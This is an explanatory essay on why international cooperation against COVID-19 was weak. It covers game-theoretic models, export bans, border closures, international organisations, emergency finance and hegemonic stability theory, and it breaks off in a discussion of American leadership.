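# International Relations Explanations for Weak Global Cooperation Against COVID-19

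## What did fighting COVID-19 require states to do together?

Doctors first saw COVID-19 in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and air travel spread it around the world within months. The economist Todd Sandler reports in *COVID-19 Activities* (2023) that the worldwide count had reached about 652 million infections and 6.65 million deaths by December 2022. The pandemic also caused severe economic damage. Industrial production in the G20, a group of large economies, fell by around 28 per cent between February and April 2020, and US unemployment reached 14.7 per cent that April.

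No world government existed to organise a response to COVID-19, and *International cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Brown and Susskind, 2020) builds its analysis on this fact. A state can tax people and pass laws to get a task done within its borders, but almost nobody can impose a task on a government without its consent. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, advises its member states and asks them for information, but it cannot command them.

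International relations is the academic field that studies how states deal with one another. Many of its scholars think that states worked together poorly against COVID-19, though they disagree about how poorly. They also use "cooperation" more narrowly than newspapers do. In *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the political scientist Jennifer Welsh (2022) uses it only for repeated dealings in which governments align their policies and commit to one another for a common goal. A government that copies its neighbour's lockdown is not cooperating in this sense.

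### The joint tasks

Six tasks needed more than one government, and an outbreak raises them in roughly this order.

1. Reporting the outbreak. Other countries can prepare only if the country with the first cases tells them, and binding WHO rules, the International Health Regulations (IHR), oblige it to do so. The trouble is that other states may then shut out its travellers and exports.
2. Sharing samples and genetic sequences. Laboratories abroad need the virus, or at least its genetic code, to make tests and vaccines. The IHR put China under no duty to share sequence data, Welsh points out, so this task rested on goodwill.
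3. Coordinating travel and trade measures. A government will report more readily if it knows roughly what restrictions will follow. In 2020 about 160 countries banned foreign travellers against WHO advice, according to the count that the political scientist Tana Johnson gives in *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis* (2020).
4. Keeping medical goods moving. No country can make all the masks, test kits and ventilators it needs, as Brown and Susskind note, and countries need them most at different moments. About eighty countries nonetheless restricted exports of medical supplies.
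5. Developing vaccines. Most candidates fail, so it makes sense to back several at once and share the results. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and Canada did share data while they reviewed the vaccines.
6. Paying for vaccines and distributing them. Somebody had to finance production, divide a limited supply and deliver doses to countries that could not afford them, which was the purpose of COVAX, a purchasing scheme that the WHO and its partners launched in 2020.

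### Public goods and free riding

Some of these tasks produce what economists call a public good. One person's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can stop others from using it. If its benefits reach all countries, it is a global public good. Brazil can act on an outbreak warning without making it less useful to Kenya, and once the warning is out, nobody can confine it to the countries that paid for the laboratories. In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) call the public-good nature of warnings obvious, but find that disclosure depends on each nation's self-interest.

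A country that benefits whether or not it pays has a reason to free ride, leaving others to pay. Even a country that does contribute tends to do too little, because it weighs its own costs and benefits and ignores what others gain. For example, a disease laboratory might cost 10 and be worth 7 to its host and 7 to each of two neighbours. It would be worth 21 to the three countries together, but a host that paid for it alone would lose 3 and so has no reason to build it.

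### Two games

Game theorists represent such situations as tables of payoffs. Both tables use numbers from Sandler. Countries A and B each need a quarantine, and each quarantine costs 5. If both quarantines are running, each country gains 7. If only one is running, the virus gets in anyway and neither country gains. Each cell lists A's net result first, then B's.

Suppose that either country can pay for both quarantines. The result is a prisoner's dilemma:

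| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 2, 2 | −3, 7 |
| A does not pay | 7, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B pays, A does better by not paying (7 against 2). If B does not pay, A still does better by not paying (0 against −3). The same is true for B, so neither pays and both end up with 0 when both could have had 2. A mutual promise to pay does not solve this by itself, because each side gains by breaking it, which international relations scholars call defecting. Johnson explains that the risk of defection shrinks when the same states deal with each other repeatedly with no definite end, and returns once governments sense that the dealings will not last.

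Now suppose that neither country can run the other's quarantine for it. The numbers then give a coordination game, also known as an assurance game:

| | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 2, 2 | −5, 0 |
| A does not act | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

A has no incentive to cheat if B acts, but it would lose 5 by acting alone. The obstacle to cooperation is therefore A's doubt that B will act. If q is the probability that B acts, A can expect 7q − 5 from acting and 0 from not acting, so it should act only if q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A deadlier disease lowers this threshold because there is more to gain from acting. If the benefit doubles to 14, the threshold falls to about 36 per cent.

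This problem is mostly hard to solve in the laboratory. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) describes experiments in which each player in a group picks a number from 1 to 7 and earns a payoff that depends on that number and the lowest number in the group. If everyone picks 7, everyone earns 130. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns 10. Picking 1 guarantees 70. Over successive rounds, the average choice fell below 2 and the lowest came close to 1. With seven other people in the group, there is a large chance that at least one will pick a lower number, so the safe choice is reasonable. Unlike these players, governments can sign treaties, which Caparrós and Finus think would help. Letting players exclude unreliable neighbours also worked in experiments. Travel bans are the nearest real equivalent, though Caparrós and Finus doubt that they can work for long in a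 connected world.

The two games can also combine. A poor country may be unable to afford its quarantine, however confident it is that others will act. Richer countries must then decide who will pay for it, which is again a prisoner's dilemma. The problem gets worse with more poor countries. In another of Sandler's examples, two countries can pay and four cannot. A rich country that covers itself and the four poor ones spends 25 to gain 7, a net loss of 18. But if one rich country has far more at stake and gains 28, it has a net gain of 3 and will pay for itself and the poor countries, even if the other rich country pays nothing.

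### Best-shot, weakest-link and summation goods

The game governments face depends a good deal on how their separate efforts combine. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods on this basis. For example, three countries' efforts of 1, 3 and 5 could combine in different ways.

For a summation good, which Barrett calls an aggregate effort, the world gets the sum of the efforts, which is 9. Cutting greenhouse gases is the usual example. One country's cuts can replace another's, so countries are strongly tempted to free ride.

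The world's supply of a weakest-link good is set by the country that contributes least. Polio eradication is an example, because the disease survives if even one country still has it. A country gains nothing by free riding, because if it does nothing, no country gets the good, itself included. States therefore face a coordination game.

For a best-shot good, the world gets 5, the largest effort, and the smaller efforts add nothing. Barrett's example is deflecting an asteroid. One capable country can do the job, but leaders would still rather that another capable country paid, as Anomaly (2009) notes in a review of Barrett's book. Countries may also duplicate one another's work, and Sandler sees this in the separate vaccine programmes of the United States, China and Russia.

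The six pandemic tasks can be sorted roughly as follows.

| Task | Kind of good | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the outbreak | Weakest-link, or threshold | One silent country can expose all the others; on another view, it is enough that a critical number of countries keep watch |
| Sharing samples and sequences | Best-shot, then summation | One laboratory that isolates the virus can serve everyone; later findings add up |
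| Travel and trade measures | Weakest-link | The laxest quarantine lets the virus through |
| Keeping medical goods moving | Summation for know-how and pooled stocks | Each country's knowledge adds to the total, though a single mask is a private good |
| Developing vaccines | Best-shot | One success, if shared, is enough |
| Paying for and distributing vaccines | Summation for the money; private good for the doses | Pledges add up, but only one person can use a dose |

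Economists disagree on some rows. Sandler puts tracking outbreaks among the weakest-link tasks, while Brown and Susskind treat surveillance as a threshold good, which is achieved once enough countries take part. Caparrós and Finus treat every measure to contain the virus as weakest-link, which is hard to reconcile with Welsh's point that rich states can take steps to protect themselves whatever poor states do. Sandler also describes a "weaker-link" good, where the smallest effort matters most but extra effort elsewhere still helps. This category probably fits slowing a virus, as opposed to eradicating it, better than weakest-link does.

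Vaccine doses are private goods, because a dose given in Toronto cannot be given again in Lagos and a seller can refuse anyone who does not pay. Supplying doses therefore poses a different problem from discovering a vaccine. Scholars call it vaccine nationalism when a government buys up doses ahead of others. That government is winning a contest over a scarce good, not free riding. Vaccination still benefits other countries, because fewer infections give the virus fewer chances to produce new variants. Sandler gives this spillover as the reason for rich countries to pay for doses abroad.

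### Six ways for cooperation to go wrong

Free riding is only one obstacle. Welsh borrows a longer list from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who studies how states design treaties.

- Enforcement: each state would rather let others bear the cost. Poor countries use outbreak information that richer ones largely pay for.
- Commitment: a promise that suits a state today may not suit it later. States routinely broke the core provisions of earlier versions of the IHR without ever leaving the treaty.
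- Distribution: states disagree over who pays and who benefits. The 2005 IHR told every country to build up its capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, and set up no fund to help the poor ones do it.
- Coordination: everyone has to settle on the same rule. Governments need an agreed trigger for travel restrictions.
- Uncertainty: states cannot see what others are doing, or what the future holds. A government may under-report cases to avoid travel bans, and nobody knows which pathogen will come next.
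- Norm exportation: some states want others to adopt their standards. Proposals to write human rights norms into a pandemic treaty could have provoked a backlash.

Welsh ranks distribution as the most important of these problems, followed by commitment and, to a lesser extent, uncertainty about behaviour. She thinks free riding becomes less important, and contrasts this with climate change, where rising emissions in a poor country can cancel out cuts made elsewhere. A poor country that uses outbreak warnings without contributing to them harms nobody, and gains little if it cannot act on them. Her argument seems right about poor states free riding on rich ones, but it does not address Sandler's dilemma, in which each rich state would like another to pay for disease control in poor countries.

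### Five explanations

These obstacles exist in every pandemic, and states have sometimes overcome them, as they did with smallpox. Scholars therefore ask why they were so hard to overcome in 2020 and 2021. Welsh mentions weak institutions, great-power rivalry, populism and nationalism. Barkil-Oteo (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 during times of competitive politics and failed institutions*, adds the absence of a dominant power, and Johnson adds the habit of blaming international organisations. Five explanations have come out of this literature.

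1. No state led: cooperation needs one dominant state that can and will bear most of the cost (the claim known as hegemonic stability theory), and no state took on that role, which places the cause in the international system.
2. Rivals feared each other's gains: the United States and China cared less about what they would gain from cooperating than about whether the other would gain more, which also places the cause in the international system.
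3. Nationalist-populist governments refused to cooperate: leaders who claimed to speak for a pure national people against corrupt elites and foreigners rejected international commitments and expert advice, which places the cause in domestic politics.
4. Leaders shifted blame abroad: politicians who faced anger at home over deaths and lockdowns accused foreign governments and the WHO, and so damaged the relationships that cooperation needed, which again places the cause in domestic politics.
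5. The global health institutions were weakly designed: member states had given the WHO and its partner bodies too little authority, money and independence to hold governments to their obligations, which places the cause in the institutions.

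## How weak was international cooperation?

All five explanations assume that cooperation failed. The usual evidence dates from the first half of 2020, when governments blocked exports of medical goods, closed their borders and could not agree on a UN Security Council resolution. In the same months, though, international lenders acted unusually fast and scientists in many countries worked from the same viral genome. How weak cooperation was depends on the task and on what one thinks governments could have done in an emergency.

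### Export restrictions

When hospitals ran short of masks, gowns and ventilators, many governments tried to keep whatever their own factories made. World Trade Organization staff counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or limited exports by 23 April 2020 (*Export Prohibitions and Restrictions*, 2020). The total is 54 if the European Union, which has a common trade policy, counts as one rather than as separate members. Most of the measures covered medical supplies, medicines and equipment, though some covered food and toilet paper. Some governments also seized shipments passing through their territory, as Demekas recalls in *The G20 has been criticised for its pandemic response. Is that fair?* (2021).

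An export ban by a large producer lowers the price at home and raises it abroad. Manufacturers at home then have less reason to expand production when the world needs more, and some will smuggle their goods out. Importing countries that fear losing their supply may impose bans of their own or pay for expensive local production. WTO staff warned of this domino effect, a prisoner's dilemma that leaves everyone with fewer masks. In a VoxEU column, economists who helped build a database of pandemic trade measures reported preliminary results suggesting that the bans raised world prices, especially for protective equipment.

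Many of these restrictions were probably legal. The main trade treaty forbids export bans but allows temporary ones to relieve a critical shortage of essential products. Governments must notify other WTO members of these bans, but by 23 April only 13 of the 46 members that had restricted exports had done so (counting the EU as one). The rest had not yet broken the rules, because they had up to six months to give notice. Without these notices, though, buyers looking for masks could not easily find out which suppliers could still sell to them.

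How long the restrictions lasted is harder to establish, because the counts disagree. One set comes from the WTO's regular monitoring reports:

- By mid-May 2020, the G20 economies had already repealed 36 per cent of their pandemic trade restrictions, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.
- By mid-May 2021, governments had ended 54 per cent of all restrictive pandemic trade measures, as the Daily Cargo News reported.
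- A later report, which Freight News covered, put the number of export restrictions since the start of the pandemic at 117, of which governments had repealed 59 per cent. That leaves about 48.
- In mid-May 2023, the WTO (2023) still counted 21.

By these numbers, export restrictions declined slowly. But *Policies affecting medical goods and services trade during the COVID-19 pandemic*, by the World Bank and the WTO, lists 134 export curbs on medical goods in May 2020 and 138 in February 2022, which would mean that they did not decline at all. The gap between the sources is too large to be explained by their different dates. Part of it probably comes from method, since the WTO asks each government to check an entry before including it in a monitoring report, while other trackers also use official websites and the press. Another possible reason is that many governments replaced a ban with a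 quota or a licence, which one list might record as a repeal and another as a restriction still in force.

Countries differed widely in their use of trade restrictions. In *COVID-era Trade Policy Interventions Affecting Medical Goods*, Evenett (2022) finds that some countries mounted an effective health response early on without restricting trade. Others imposed restrictions but quickly withdrew them once they saw the side effects. A third group removed them very slowly or not at all.

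Governments opened trade as well as closing it, as defenders of the trading system point out, but this is weak evidence of cooperation. In the VoxEU data, export curbs on medical goods covered $135 billion of trade, at 2019 values, and measures easing imports covered $165 billion. A government that cuts its tariff on masks during a shortage is trying to get more masks for itself, and the VoxEU economists attribute both kinds of measure to that motive.

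### Closed borders

Border closures are a less clear sign of failure. The roughly 160 national bans on foreign travellers went against WHO advice, but the advice did not bind governments and may not have been right for every country. *Working together*, a chapter of a 2025 evaluation led by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, concludes that closures probably had no effect on the course of the outbreak. This seems too sweeping. New Zealand kept the virus out for long periods by closing its border, though few other countries could have done the same.

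The evaluators' claims about the costs of border closures are better supported. The closures disrupted trade, emptied hotels and reduced the money that migrants sent home, which hurt poorer economies most. About 1.5 million fewer refugees and asylum seekers arrived in 2020 than expected, and some states used the pandemic as a pretext for keeping them out.

The stronger criticism of governments is that they had no common rule for travel restrictions. Each decided for itself when to close its borders, which countries to ban and on what conditions to reopen. Even Demekas, who thinks critics expect too much of international cooperation, counts coordinated travel restrictions among the global public goods that governments needed to supply together.

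### Summits and the Security Council

On 23 March 2020 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appealed for a ceasefire in every armed conflict so that countries could fight the virus. In early April he said that armed groups in almost a dozen countries had responded positively. Members of the Security Council, the UN body responsible for peace and security, argued for three months over a resolution supporting the appeal. The United States would not accept any mention of the WHO, and China would not accept American wording about states' commitments to transparency. The Council adopted Resolution 2532 on 1 July, 100 days after the appeal and, according to UNIDIR's *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN's global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020), 111 days after the WHO had declared a pandemic. The text mentioned neither the WHO nor the IHR.

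By then the opportunity for a ceasefire had passed. Crisis Group, a research organisation that follows armed conflicts, found that only one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army, cited the resolution when offering to stop fighting. The Colombian government rejected the offer. Nobody can know whether a resolution in April would have done better, since many ceasefires collapse anyway. But the delay suggests how weak cooperation was, because agreeing would have required almost no sacrifice from Council members, who did not have to give up masks or money.

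The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, did no better at its ministerial meeting that March. Welsh writes that it ended without a joint statement, and that the participants reportedly could not agree on a name for the disease because American officials insisted on "Wuhan virus". G20 leaders did issue a statement promising to put $5 trillion into the world economy, but it did not call for an end to export bans. Demekas describes most of the economic plan that followed as a collation of uncoordinated national measures.

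### Organisations that kept working

The evidence so far is about governments. In *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra (2021) studied the organisations that governments have set up and reached a much more positive conclusion. From an existing dataset of the 78 politically most relevant international organisations since 1950, they analysed 75, reading their websites for activity between March and June 2020. They scored each organisation from 0 to 5, depending on whether it had responded, taken on new tasks and created new policy instruments, such as funds or training programmes.

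| Score | Response | Organisations | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | None, or statements only | 22 (29%) | International Whaling Commission; Central African Economic and Monetary Union |
| 2–3 | Existing tasks and instruments | 35 (47%) | Universal Postal Union; WTO |
| 4–5 | New tasks or new instruments | 18 (24%) | International Monetary Fund (IMF); EU |

Fifty-three of the 75 (71 per cent) continued or expanded their work. In *Immune to COVID?*, Debre and Dijkstra sum up the result as "more multilateralism — not less".

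Debre and Dijkstra also found that organisations with more staff were more likely to respond. An organisation with ten times the staff of another had a 1.6 times higher probability of responding in some way. Formal authority mattered less, although there was weak evidence that organisations were more likely to respond if their own officials could propose policy. Whether the United States and China were both members made no measurable difference. Debre and Dijkstra admit that joint membership is a crude measure of rivalry, and suggest that the two powers may have had little chance to block anything because many governing bodies were not meeting.

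The scores measure activity, and Debre and Dijkstra say that they did not assess effectiveness. The WTO counts among the organisations that carried on because it issued a joint statement with the IMF and some updates on trade statistics, even though dozens of its members were restricting exports at the time. The EU received the highest score even though the president of its executive, the European Commission, had apologised to Italy for its slow help. A high score may even reflect failure elsewhere, as when the WHO took on the management of medical supply chains after normal trade had broken down. The study does rule out the claim that the pandemic brought the whole system of international organisations to a halt.

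### Emergency money

The IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, is one of the better examples in that study. It opened new short-term credit lines and redirected existing funds to emergency relief. The OECD evaluators found that it put speed first, while the World Bank, which lends for development, paid more attention to whether borrowers could carry the debt. The two sometimes disagreed about this, but they worked together to press for official debt relief.

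G20 countries cooperated to some extent in 2020 through the Debt Service Suspension Initiative. It let 73 low-income countries postpone, but not cancel, payments on loans from other governments so that they could spend the money on health. Private lenders and institutions such as the World Bank did not have to take part. Demekas reports that almost half of the eligible countries had not used the scheme by January 2021, because they worried that markets would then refuse to lend to them.

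In August 2021 the IMF issued $650 billion of special drawing rights, a reserve asset that members can exchange for hard currency. It was the largest issue in the Fund's history. However, each member's share depends on its weight in the Fund, so emerging and developing countries received only about $275 billion, and most of the rest went to rich states that had little need for it.

All this was real cooperation, on a scale few would have predicted from the quarrels over masks. It was also easier than sharing masks, because the IMF and the World Bank already had staff, money and lending rules, and a loan to Ghana does not take supplies from a German hospital.

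### Scientists and governments

Cooperation was easier in science because a genome is a public good. On 11 January 2020 a team in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen published the virus's genetic sequence through a colleague in Australia, although China's health authorities had told laboratories not to release such data. Vaccine developers abroad could start work within days. Doctors also shared the work of testing treatments. The WHO's Solidarity trial pooled more than 11,000 hospital patients in 30 countries, and by October 2020 it had shown that four drugs, including hydroxychloroquine, had little or no effect on deaths. Most countries would have needed far longer to find enough patients alone.

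Whether this counts as international cooperation depends on the definition. Welsh's narrow one is the last step on a scale of dealings between states:

- Competition: governments bid against each other for scarce equipment, or try to secure a vaccine for themselves.
- Diffusion: governments learn from one another's policies, often with hardly any contact. Western countries watched South Korea in this way.
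- Coordination: governments agree on a common rule or a joint effort, such as shared research into treatments.
- Political cooperation: governments also bind themselves to one another, which is the only step that meets her definition.

In her account, the first six months consisted mostly of diffusion. Coordination came later and remained limited, and there was almost no political cooperation. She credits networks of scientists, including the outbreak alert service ProMED, with supplying information that policymakers needed, but sharing between governments stayed limited and ad hoc despite appeals from the UN and the WHO.

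Scientific success is poor evidence that states were cooperating politically. Zhang, a scientist, released the viral genome sequence without a promise from any government. The Solidarity trial needed permission from health ministries, but none of them had to make sacrifices at home in return for a promise from abroad. These successes do show that distrust between governments was not enough to stop useful work across borders.

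### The 2025 evaluation

The OECD led the widest official evaluation of the response. *What we learned from COVID-19*, by Staur, says more than 60 organisations contributed. The evaluation asks whether development and humanitarian aid between 2020 and 2022 met countries' needs, whether the different efforts fitted together, whether they achieved their aims and whether they used time and money well. The evaluators drew on case studies, interviews, data on financial flows and a synthesis of more than 100 earlier evaluations.

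International cooperation had several successes. Donors paid out $126 billion for the COVID-19 response, and official health aid rose by 73 per cent between 2019 and 2020. Agencies that used existing partners and flexible funds got money out very quickly. Regional groups often did better than global ones. The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, led by Mexico, held its first meeting on the virus on 30 January 2020, the day the WHO declared an international emergency, and later created a network of experts. New Zealand included its Pacific neighbours in its own vaccine purchases, and the whole group reached its vaccination targets.

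Still, the evaluators conclude that the response did not meet most of its stated goals. They say that the WHO gave too little leadership and that no mechanism guided how much aid each country received. Most donors paid into joint funds but also ran national schemes. Some UN agencies launched their own appeals despite the UN's joint humanitarian appeal. Above all, rich governments financed COVAX while buying up the doses it needed. By the end of 2022, low-income countries had given 34 doses per 100 people, compared with 212 in high-income countries.

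The contributors' judgments call for some caution, because many of them are donors and Staur chairs the OECD's committee of donor countries. They trace the worst failures to purchasing contracts, export bans and border rules, which aid agencies do not control, and this finding is convenient for those agencies. But they are also criticising their own governments, and the vaccine orders support their account. By June 2021 high-income countries had ordered six billion doses, while COVAX had secured 2.3 billion.

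### Why the verdicts differ

These scholars and evaluators rarely dispute one another's facts, but they count different things and judge them by different standards. Some count activity, such as meetings, statements and new programmes. Others count outputs, such as money paid out or agreements signed, and still others count outcomes, such as vaccinations and deaths.

| | What they mainly count | Standard of comparison | Verdict |
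|---|---|---|---|
| Debre and Dijkstra | Activity of 75 organisations | Their established tasks and tools | Most coped and some grew |
| Demekas | Agreements in the G20 | What was feasible | Short of ideal, but better than critics allege |
| Welsh | Commitments between governments | What the pandemic demanded | Failure, with some late improvement |
| OECD | Aid, and whether it met its goals | Needs and stated goals | Much good work, goals missed |

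Whether aid looks weak depends on what it is compared with. Aid from the main donors rose from 0.30 per cent of their national income in 2019 to 0.33 per cent in 2020, an increase of a tenth in a year of severe pressure on budgets. But the evaluators say it fell far short of what poor countries needed.

Demekas makes the most careful argument for lower expectations. He says governments coordinate successfully when they agree on the problem and the remedy, when each gains more by keeping its promises than by breaking them, and when somebody can check and enforce compliance. The pandemic met none of these conditions. It was a new problem, so governments could not rely on repeated dealings to enforce promises, and the benefits of lockdowns and vaccines went first to the country that paid for them. He rejects the comparison with the financial crisis of 2008, when the G20 pushed through joint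 banking reforms, because finance was so integrated across borders that no country could make the necessary reforms alone.

Feasibility is the right standard for anyone looking for causes, since there is little point in explaining why governments did not do the impossible. But anything governments failed to do can be called infeasible afterwards, and so excused. Demekas was also defending the record of the G20's Saudi presidency, which he had served as a senior adviser. He does criticize the G20, though, calling its failure to follow up its own pledge of a global initiative on pandemic preparedness perhaps its biggest missed opportunity. Evenett's findings suggest a stricter test than Demekas applies. If some governments got through the first wave without restricting trade, and others soon lifted their restrictions, then more restraint was feasible for at least some of the rest.

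### The record by task

By that standard, the result varies a good deal across the six tasks and emergency finance.

| Task | Cooperation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the outbreak | Weak at the start | The WHO learned of the Wuhan cases from a local website and ProMED, not from a formal notification by Beijing |
| Sharing samples and sequences | Strong among scientists, patchy among governments | Early release of the genome; limited official sharing of data and materials |
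| Travel and trade measures | Weak | About 160 travel bans with no common rule |
| Keeping medical goods moving | Weak in early 2020, uneven later | 80 countries and territories with export restrictions, some of which never lifted them |
| Developing vaccines | Mixed | Shared research and regulatory data, but separate national programmes |
| Paying for and distributing vaccines | Substantial money, poor distribution | COVAX delivered almost two billion doses, many of them late |
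| Emergency finance | Fairly strong | IMF lending and reserves; partial debt suspension |

Cooperation was strongest where the giver lost nothing by sharing, or where an organisation already had the staff and authority to act. It was weakest where a government would have had to give up scarce goods while its own hospitals were full. Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because Security Council members quarrelled over wording even though agreeing would not have required them to give up anything.

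Any explanation must also account for differences between countries and over time. Some governments never restricted exports, although they faced the same virus and the same absence of a world leader. The EU is the hardest case to explain because its members' behaviour changed so quickly. In March 2020 France and Germany, two of its richest members, were restricting exports of medical supplies that their neighbours badly needed. Within months, they and the other EU governments had agreed to borrow jointly for a 750 billion euro recovery fund, although many had long refused to consider joint borrowing.

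## Did cooperation fail because no state led it?

The claim that cooperation needs a leader comes from *The World in Depression* (1973), in which the economic historian Charles Kindleberger tried to explain why the Great Depression was so deep and lasted so long. Kindleberger wrote about banks and trade, but political scientists drew from the book a general account of when states work together. Some of them returned to it as governments closed their borders in March 2020.

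### What a leader supplies

In Kindleberger's account, a banking crisis in Vienna in 1931 turned a serious recession into a catastrophe. According to Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, German banks held deposits in Vienna and London banks had lent to Germany, so the crisis spread to Berlin and then to London and New York. Investors who could not tell which banks were sound began to fear for all of them.

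A large, quick loan to Austria might have contained the panic, but nobody made one. Kindleberger (1988) recalls in *The 1930s and the 1980s* that the Bank for International Settlements tried to raise the money, but it had only just opened and was too small. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to central Europe. In Kindleberger's view, the United States and France had not yet recognized their international responsibilities.

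Kindleberger thought the world economy needed one country to do three things:

- Keep its market open to goods that producers cannot sell elsewhere. After the 1929 crash the prices of coffee, copper, rubber and similar imports fell by 10 to 25 per cent, and the countries that exported them needed a buyer. The United States raised its tariffs instead, and more than forty countries retaliated.
- Lend more abroad when business is bad. American lending had dried up during the stock market boom, which squeezed Germany, Australia and Argentina.
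- Lend in a panic to those who have run short of cash, as a central bank does for banks at home.

Britain had done this before 1914, and the United States did it after 1945. In between, Kindleberger wrote, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". He usually spoke of responsibility or leadership. The name "hegemonic stability" comes from the literature he inspired, as Meardon explains in *On Kindleberger and Hegemony*. In that literature, a hegemon is a state with far more power than the others.

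### When one state will pay alone

Hegemonic stability theory offers a way around free riding. The paper *Hegemonic stability theory*, an empirical assessment of the idea, interprets Kindleberger as arguing that only a hegemon has both the power and the motive to provide a public good alone.

For example, suppose a public good costs 100 and is worth 300 to the world. A state that receives 40 per cent of the benefit gains 120, so it will pay the whole cost and still come out 20 ahead, even though other countries get 180 for nothing. If its share falls to 30 per cent, it gains only 90 and would lose 10 by paying. The threshold is the cost divided by the world's benefit, which is one third here. On this view, cooperation breaks down when the largest state's share drops below the threshold and no other state's share has risen above it.

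The same numbers can represent a state that is able but unwilling to lead, a case that matters a good deal for 2020. Suppose the country with 40 per cent would receive its 120 over ten years, but its president counts only the 60 due before the next election. The country is as rich as before and would still gain by paying, yet its government does not pay.

### Can a small group replace a hegemon?

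Political scientists had found weaknesses in hegemonic stability theory long before COVID-19. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes a benevolent version, in which the leader pays, from a coercive one, in which it uses its power on the other states. Both versions assume that the issue involves a public good and that the other states cannot organise themselves. He thinks the second assumption is likely to be false.

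In the example, the state with 30 per cent can look for a partner. A state with 20 per cent gains 60, so the two together gain 150 from a good that costs 100. If they split the cost 60 to 40, the larger state has a net gain of 30 and the smaller one 20.

Snidal goes further and argues that a hegemon's decline may leave the world better off. For example, suppose a second unit of the same good costs another 100 and is worth another 200. The state with 40 per cent would gain only 80 from it and would not buy it, but a group of states with 60 per cent between them would gain 120 and would. The world would then have more of the good, and several countries would share the cost. The smaller states also have more reason to contribute once the hegemon has declined, because they can no longer count on it to pay for the first unit.

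Forming such a group is harder than the numbers suggest. The state with 30 per cent is only 10 points short, so almost any partner would do, but each possible partner can wait for another to volunteer. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of how great powers handle global crises, accepts that a small group can do a hegemon's job, but only if an institution holds it together. Otherwise its members face the usual problems of mistrust, poor information and broken promises.

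Institutions are also central to the best-known reply to the theory. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) grants that American power helped to create the postwar economic regimes, meaning the rules and expectations that states share on an issue. But he argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so they can last after the hegemon has declined. He also saw the decline as partly a matter of will, writing that by the 1980s the United States was less willing than before to define its interests in a way that suited Europe and Japan. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) restated the prediction that the United States would invest less in leadership and that cooperation could persist anyway.

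The experience of COVID-19 partly supports Keohane. Most of the organisations that Debre and Dijkstra studied kept working in 2020, and the IMF lent quickly under existing rules. His distinction also suggests that cooperation would be harder where no regime existed. States had no regime for dividing up a new vaccine, so they had to build one during the emergency.

### What the United States did in 2020

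The United States had led earlier responses to disease. The political scientist Steve Saideman bases his case on this in *COVID-19 Breathes Life into Hegemonic Stability Theory* (2020), a Duck of Minerva blog post from the first weeks of the pandemic. He argues that the WHO relied on the United States for experts, soldiers, money and leadership in an emergency. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is the clearest example. In September 2014 the Security Council unanimously adopted an American-drafted resolution on Ebola with 134 co-sponsors, and the United States sent almost 3,000 troops to the region.

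In 2020 the United States did very little to lead a global response. Drezner (2020) writes in *The Song Remains the Same* that the Trump administration stymied joint responses at the G7, the G20, the UN and the WHO. When the European Commission and several governments held a conference in May 2020 that raised 7.4 billion euros for tests, treatments and vaccines, the United States did not take part. That September it refused to join COVAX.

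Kindleberger's three services have rough equivalents in a pandemic, though the first is reversed, because the world faced a shortage of masks in 2020 rather than the unsold goods of 1930.

| Service | In the 1930s | In a pandemic | The United States in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open market | Buy goods that producers cannot sell | Keep exporting scarce medical goods | Held back protective equipment, as China had done |
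| Lending in bad times | Long-term loans abroad | Money for vaccines and health care in poorer countries | Gave aid of its own, but stayed out of COVAX |
| Lending in a panic | Emergency loans to foreign banks | Dollars for foreign central banks | Lent on a very large scale |

A leading state can pay for a best-shot good such as a vaccine and help poor countries meet the standard that a weakest-link good requires, but it cannot report another country's outbreak. The delays in Wuhan came before anyone could have organised a joint response, and Saideman accepts that the virus would have escaped even if the United States had been willing to lead. He argues that American leadership could still have limited the spread, through earlier American tests and a better-resourced WHO. That seems plausible, but nobody can say how much difference it would have made.

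### Why China did not take over

China had an opportunity to lead. By March 2020 it had mostly contained the virus at home, and Drezner writes that it sent medical goods to hard-hit European countries and promised billions of dollars for the global response. It gained little influence from this. Some of the goods were substandard. Foreign governments suspected that China had concealed information early on, and Chinese diplomats threatened those who said so.

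Saideman adds that cooperation on health depends on credible information, and that an authoritarian government's first instinct in a crisis is to deny the problem and limit what people know. If he is right, China was badly placed to lead on outbreaks however much money it spent. But his argument cannot be about dictatorship alone, since he also blames the elected American government for hiding the scale of its outbreak.

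Drezner thinks that China also faces a tighter limit on what it can spend than the United States does, because the United States borrows in a currency that the rest of the world wants to hold and China does not. On this evidence, China only partly resembles the Britain of 1931. It could afford much of what a leader supplies, but it lacked a currency like the dollar and the trust of other governments.

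### Unable or unwilling?

Kindleberger's phrase covers two different failures. In the theory, the cause is the distribution of power between states. That explanation fits if the United States could not lead in 2020, but not if it could have led and chose not to.

Drezner's article asks a different question, whether the pandemic would transform world politics, but its main finding is relevant here. He concludes from the first six months that the pandemic had barely changed the distribution of power. In a May 2020 survey of international relations scholars, 54 per cent disagreed that it had fundamentally altered that distribution and 31 per cent agreed. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, put $2 trillion into the economy, twice what it had in the months after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Congress authorised another $2 trillion of spending, and interest rates fell. Since the United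 States could borrow so much so cheaply, it did not lack the money to lead.

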